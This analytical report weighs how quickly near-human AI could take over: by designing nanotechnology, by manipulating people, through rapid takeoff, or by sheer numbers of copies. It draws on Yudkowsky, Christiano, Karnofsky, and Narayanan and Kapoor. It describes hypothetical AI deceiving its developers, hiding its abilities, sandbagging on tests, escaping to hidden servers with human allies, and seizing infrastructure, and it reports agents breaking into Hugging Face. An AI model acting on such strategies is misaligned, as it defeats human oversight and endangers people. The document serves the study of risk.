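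This is the simplest argument against getting nanotechnology right on paper, but it assumes that nobody can fix a mistake and that the machine can't tolerate one. Suppose instead that each step works 99% of the time, and the builder detects and repairs 99% of the failures. Only one step in 10,000 then fails permanently, and a process of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. Or suppose the builder repairs nothing, but the machine still works with up to 15 faulty parts. With an average of about 10 faults, it will work about 95% of the time. Cells survive in a similar way, by checking their DNA as they copy it and replacing damaged proteins.

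Error correction works well against random accidents in different steps, but much less well against errors in the designer's understanding. If an AI's model is wrong about one kind of bond, every part that uses that bond will fail in the same way, and spare parts of the same design won't help. The repair system might depend on the same mistake. One good experiment could reveal the error, and the AI could then correct every part at once. How long the project takes therefore depends largely on how many such errors there are and whether the AI can discover several at a time.

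### Inventions that took decades

*AGI Ruin* describes a plan in which the proteins work more or less as soon as someone mixes them. In titotal's analysis, the plan has five tasks. The AI has to fool the people who make and mix the proteins, design a first factory, use that to build a second, design a weapon, and coordinate the weapon worldwide. By titotal's estimate, the chance is over 99% that at least one of these tasks is too hard to calculate for the plan to work within the first few tries.

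That number is a guess, as titotal says, and it applies only to a plan with almost no experiments. Experiments would improve the AI's chances but make the plan slower and harder to hide. The AI might have to buy equipment, hire staff and give them a convincing explanation of the work. Simulations can take days or weeks, and someone has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the pace of research then, if they were possible at all. AI would shorten that, but titotal doubted it would do so by as much as many people expect.

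*Contra EY* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. Decades of earlier work made it possible for Lockheed to design and build a jet fighter in 143 days, and for Moderna to make the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. By the essay's count, it took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aircraft, at least 30 years for LEDs to become useful for lighting, and 36 years to get from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced vaccine. The essay concludes that an AI would also need about 30 years, because it would depend on human hands until it had built something to replace them.

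The comparison with established technologies is fair, but 30 years is not a good estimate. As one reader replied, many inventions sat idle for years because nobody funded them or because a necessary material didn't exist yet. Lack of money also held back diamond mechanosynthesis. A large, well-funded group of AI researchers would avoid much of that delay. Another reader agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but expected it to be much faster than people if they cooperated with it. Working in secret would slow it down.

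### A million superintelligences

In a discussion of titotal's work, one commenter argued that a million superintelligences working for a year could plausibly invent nanotechnology. Nobody knows how much research it would take, so the commenter suggested spreading the probability over many possible amounts. For illustration, a tenfold increase over all the research done so far might have a 5% chance of being enough, and each further tenfold increase might have a 5% chance if the earlier ones weren't enough. A millionfold increase would then have about a 26% chance of success.

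This is a reasonable way to think about a problem of unknown difficulty. The commenter also argued that a sceptic in 1600 could have dismissed flying machines for much the same reasons. titotal replied that a sceptic who said then that flying machines were at least a century away would have been right. Both agreed that the problem is extremely hard and that people won't solve it soon.

But the argument concerns superintelligence, and it counts both testing and thinking, which would not grow at the same rate. A company could greatly increase the amount of thinking within days by running a million copies of a near-human AI, but it couldn't add scanning probe microscopes, or chemists who make molecules for them, nearly as fast. A superintelligence might compensate for the shortage by learning far more from each experiment. An AI slightly better than people would, by definition, learn only slightly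 more from the same result than a good scientist does, though it could spend far longer thinking about it.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that nobody could afford to train a system through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, so its abilities would have to carry over from very different tasks. A superintelligence's abilities may carry over that way. Near-human AI might well be good at chemistry, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be good at a kind of engineering that neither it nor anyone else has practiced.

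### Where AI has already replaced experiments

AlphaFold is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Working out a protein's structure in a laboratory used to take months or years, and AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. *AGI Ruin* says critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold learned patterns that let it predict structures without solving the Schrödinger equation. An AI might find similar shortcuts for mechanosynthesis.

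AlphaFold could learn those patterns only because biologists had spent about fifty years measuring well over 100,000 protein structures and putting them in a public database. Mechanosynthesis has no such database, and researchers have demonstrated only a handful of reactions. An AI could learn from calculations instead, but it would copy their errors.

In 2022, *Contra EY* listed several things AlphaFold couldn't do, such as predict how a protein fits together with other molecules. By 2024, a new version could do much of this, so sceptics should be careful not to assume that the limits of current tools are permanent. But predicting the shape of a molecule that evolution has already made work is still a long way from designing a kind of factory that nobody has seen.

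AI's results in mathematics in 2026 show how fast it can progress when a computer can check its work. But Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that to check a predicted protein function, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Nanotechnology also needs physical experiments, and they are harder.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 working scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection, and 41% said they had a bigger backlog of untested ideas. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking what the AI had produced. The sample came from online panels and may include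 too many keen users of AI, and the figures are people's impressions rather than measurements. Still, the results are what we would expect if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

### Human hands and robot hands

An AI without robots has to tell people what to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well that works. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of standard biology tasks without a teacher. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared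 with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

AI may still have helped a little. People who had it did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues combined all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

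The trial is evidence that good written advice can't quickly replace practical skill, but it is weak evidence about near-human AI. The models used are well over a year old, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. An AI with money would also hire professionals instead of novices. Professionals would have the practical skills but would also be more likely to notice if something was wrong.

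Robots could eventually do this work, and automated laboratories made progress in 2026. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a "robot scientist" that studies baker's yeast. It forms hypotheses, proposes experiments, evaluates the results and uses them to refine what it knows. According to Riddle's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has a laboratory in which robots have replaced the benches. Other automated laboratories work around the clock on anything from batteries to cancer treatments, though the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests that they still need human help.

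*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that Google has gone further by letting AI agents revise their own experiments. The agents design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot, read the results and plan the next round. Software keeps an up-to-date model of the workbench and checks each instruction for problems such as collisions or empty containers before the robot carries it out. In one project, the agents identified a molecule that seemed better, but a control experiment showed that it didn't really recognise its target. The agents changed their design rules and got better results in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot.

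That project shows that AI can speed up experiments but still needs them, since the agents' mistake looked like a success until they ran the control. Moving liquids between small wells is also much easier to automate than working on single atoms in a vacuum. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be extremely expensive.

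### How long might it take?

Epoch AI found only one public estimate of how quickly advanced AI could build a particular technology, Damon Binder's study of how fast robots could expand solar power. Epoch AI also quotes Cotra's prediction that molecular nanotechnology is likely to arrive a year or two after "a vast population of superhuman AI agents" gets to work. Like the argument about a million superintelligences, this prediction is about AI well beyond human level.

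A simple model shows what an estimate for near-human AI would depend on. Suppose the thinking takes no time, and the project consists of rounds of experiments, each depending on the results of the one before. Extra laboratories can make each round bigger but can't reduce the number of rounds. The numbers of rounds below are invented.

| Rounds needed | One week per round | One day per round |
|---|---|---|
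| 1,000 | 19 years | 2.7 years |
| 300 | 5.8 years | 10 months |
| 50 | 11 months | 7 weeks |

To finish within months, an AI would need few rounds or very fast ones. A single round could easily take more than a week at present, because chemists may first have to make a new molecule to use as a tool. A self-copying machine would need many more reactions than CBN has shown, tools that can make more tools, moving parts that don't stick, a power supply and a way to correct mistakes. Fifty rounds seems far too few for all that, unless the designer understands the chemistry much better than anyone does now.

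So an AI slightly better than people would probably need years to design destructive nanotechnology, even with plenty of money and willing human help, and longer if it had to work in secret. Nobody has built this technology, though, and an unexpected shortcut like AlphaFold could prove this estimate wrong. But the same AI could run AI research experiments on computers, without chemists or microscopes, so it would probably produce a more capable successor long before it produced a nanofactory.

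## Are early systems safe if the three claims fail?

The three claims affect one another in several ways, so judging each separately and then combining the answers gives the wrong result. For example, if near-human AI would build a smarter successor long before it built a nanofactory, its own skill at nanotechnology matters less than how soon the successor arrives.

### How the claims depend on one another

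Whether takeoff is rapid has the largest effect on how much time people gain if the other two claims fail. Suppose near-human AI can't sway whole populations and would need ten years to design destructive nanotechnology. If takeoff also lasts many years, people have a long time to study AI with these limits. If it lasts six months, a superintelligence that could attempt both will soon exist, and people will have had little time to study the weaker AI.

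An AI that was good at manipulation could also get people to do its laboratory work, although paying them would often work just as well. It might talk its developers into skipping safety checks or giving it more computing power, which would speed up takeoff. Nanofactories that made computer chips would end the hardware shortage that might otherwise slow takeoff.

Nanotechnology would be most useful to an AI that wanted to do without people. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which people provide through global supply chains. An AI that killed everyone next year would probably lose mains electricity within days or weeks. A few copies might keep running on solar panels while robots scavenged for parts, but today's robots are far from able to rebuild a chip industry. Self-copying nanomachines that needed only air and sunlight would end this dependence on people. Without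 them or something similar, an AI has a strong reason to keep people alive and working until robots can replace them.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong if we ignore these connections. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a rapid takeoff. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that some AI can manipulate whole populations within a year of the first near-human system, and a 40% chance that some AI can build destructive nanotechnology by then. If it doesn't happen, those chances are only 5% and 2%. The overall chances are then 18.5% for manipulation and 13.4% for nanotechnology.

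| Outcome | Multiplying the overall chances | Allowing for takeoff's effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three happen | 0.7% | 6% |
| None of them happens | 49% | 65% |

Multiplying the probabilities makes the worst case look about eight times less likely than it is. It also understates the chance of the best case, because outcomes that share a cause tend to happen together or not at all.

All three claims partly depend on how far good thinking can replace experiments. Someone who expects a shortage of experiments to stop a rapid takeoff should expect nanotechnology to be slow for much the same reason, and is probably wrong about both if wrong about either.

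Multiplying also assumes that disaster requires all three, though a rapid takeoff alone might be enough. AI might do terrible harm in some other way, so the 65% in the table is not the chance that people are safe.

### Duller dangers

Paul Christiano makes a similar point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He agrees that if somebody magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, the result could look like Yudkowsky's story. But he says companies will build weaker AI first. By the time any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, he expects earlier systems either to have killed people "in more boring ways" or to have radically advanced human research.

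Yudkowsky could answer that an AI might hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. Christiano thinks training would prevent this. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and systems that hold back score worse, so training selects against them. An AI that could develop nanotechnology would therefore have had predecessors that did something almost as impressive.

This argument is convincing for abilities that developers train directly, such as programming. It is less convincing for abilities that nobody tests, since training doesn't penalize a model for concealing them. In a rapid takeoff, the slightly less impressive predecessor might also be only a few weeks older.

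Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how AI would tackle large technical projects. He expects developers to train AI on small tasks with quick feedback, and AI to then combine those skills in big collaborations that at first include many people. If so, a project as large as a nanofactory would be hard to keep secret, at least early on.

He argues that AI will probably become superhuman at research before manipulation. Developers train AI mainly for research and give it research tools, and many copies can work together. People are also probably worse at research than at persuasion, because they didn't evolve to do it. The evidence since then is mixed. AI now beats elite debaters in written debates and solves famous mathematical problems, but it still does open-ended research badly.

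Christiano's most hopeful prediction was that AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has reached roughly that point, but METR measured how fast models improve, not how fast they become safer. Alignment research would benefit less if people had trouble telling good work from bad. Christiano thinks checking is much easier than doing in almost every field. Experts rejected two AI-written papers without hesitation, which is a small piece of evidence for this. But according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, such reviewers have already spent months answering the same questions themselves, which is an unusual advantage.

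All this counts against the nanotechnology story, but it doesn't make early systems safe. In one of Christiano's two alternatives, a less advanced AI kills people by simpler means. In the other, AI transforms research, which helps only if people can trust the AI doing the research. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on many points, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt "coup". He also thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it.

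Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, has since become more alarmed about the near future. He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario he has in mind. In this scenario, a group of AI agents gains control of the company that made it and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the US government.

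This scenario requires a rapid takeoff, because the copies are superhuman, but it doesn't require nanotechnology. It is mainly a warning that the near-human period could be very short. Christiano also doubts that inexperience with the outside world would hold such a system back. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre.

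The first step of the scenario has a small precedent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. By December, the UK AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's newest models could take over its hardest simulated company network without help. AI can therefore do serious harm even if all three claims are false. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the break-in fits the reassuring argument in one respect, because people discovered it and could study what had gone wrong.

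### Could human-level AI win by numbers?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat people by outnumbering them, even if it were no smarter than they are. He leaves aside whether AI would have that goal and asks what would happen if systems with human-like skills in research and planning worked together against humanity.

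His calculation relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using figures based on an earlier report by Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year.

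Three hundred million copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, and each might be as skilled as a highly paid scientist or programmer. They could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. The figure of 300 million is very rough. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million. But Chan and colleagues used a different method and reached a range of 2 million to 200 million, so a workforce of this size is plausible.

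To win, the copies would need computers that people couldn't switch off. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, or stay on their developer's servers while pretending to do their jobs. They could then build up money, allies and weapons until they were strong enough to fight. He doesn't think companies could prevent this just by running very few copies, because a great deal of computing power would then be in other uses, and a single escaped AI could gradually acquire enough of it to multiply.

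Money is the first of several practical difficulties. Whoever ran the copies would own their earnings, so an AI would have to steal or divert its share. Governments can freeze bank accounts, and 300 million new workers offering similar services would drive down the price of those services.

Hardware is a bigger problem. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. A million copies would need 100,000 such chips, which would be hard to rent without raising suspicion. A hidden site with a thousand chips could run about 10,000 copies, comparable to the staff of a large company but far too few to match humanity. (These figures are this report's calculations, not Karnofsky's.) The hundreds of millions of copies could run only in the huge data centres that companies own and can switch off. More efficient software would ease this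 limit, but large gains would raise the question of takeoff again.

People would also resist, but Karnofsky doubts they would act in time on the warning signs he expects, because revolutions often go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. He also thinks competition between AI companies would offer little protection if their AI systems sided with one another.

If the three claims fail, the safety of early systems still depends on whether they would rebel. Copies of one model probably have similar aims, which would make cooperation easier for them than for human rebels. But people can test a copy thousands of times in invented situations, and catching one would cast suspicion on all the others. An AI that recognised the tests could behave well until it saw a real opportunity. Patel reports that an important disagreement in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil was over how well AI systems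 would treat people they vastly outnumbered, and how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice.

Karnofsky's argument shows a weakness in the case that early systems are safe, which is usually based on what one near-human system could do. Millions of them together could be very powerful. But they would need many steps to defeat humans in the way he describes, and this would probably take long enough for people to notice some of them. Winning would be much easier for the AIs if people had already put them in charge of companies, robots and weapons.

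### How slowly does power spread?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives reasons to expect that to take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Somebody has to turn a new AI method into a useful product, people have to start using it, and organisations and laws have to adapt, and there is a limit to how fast each stage can happen.

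The follow-up *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began to select them automatically. Institutions can be far slower to adopt new technology. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that doubled its intelligence overnight would still have no authority to run a power station. They also reject fast takeoff because they think better technical design can't overcome the outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI.

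This is a persuasive account of how businesses adopt AI. It is less reassuring about an AI that takes power without permission, since such an AI doesn't need to wait for a company to approve a purchase. Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to delay a takeoff inside an AI company. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the slow spread, the speed limits, and the claim that people can control AI well enough without aligning it.

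Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control of this kind "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The break-in at Hugging Face makes that harder to accept. They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The chatbot in the investment-fund experiment and Claude in the quiz both misled people more effectively than human persuaders did. But the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not trained teams, so the prediction could still hold where people have more to lose.

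Their position has changed somewhat. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it as correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He said he wasn't very worried about this, and he thought no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

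In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November to study what slows AI's effects on society. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly those effects occur, but they also expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want to measure progress towards self-improvement so that there is some early warning.

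Kapoor and colleagues now recommend many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. The most important is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call it the most neglected defence today and say that institutions need serious reform. So even if they are right that AI's power will spread slowly, early systems could do a lot of damage unless people use the time to prepare.
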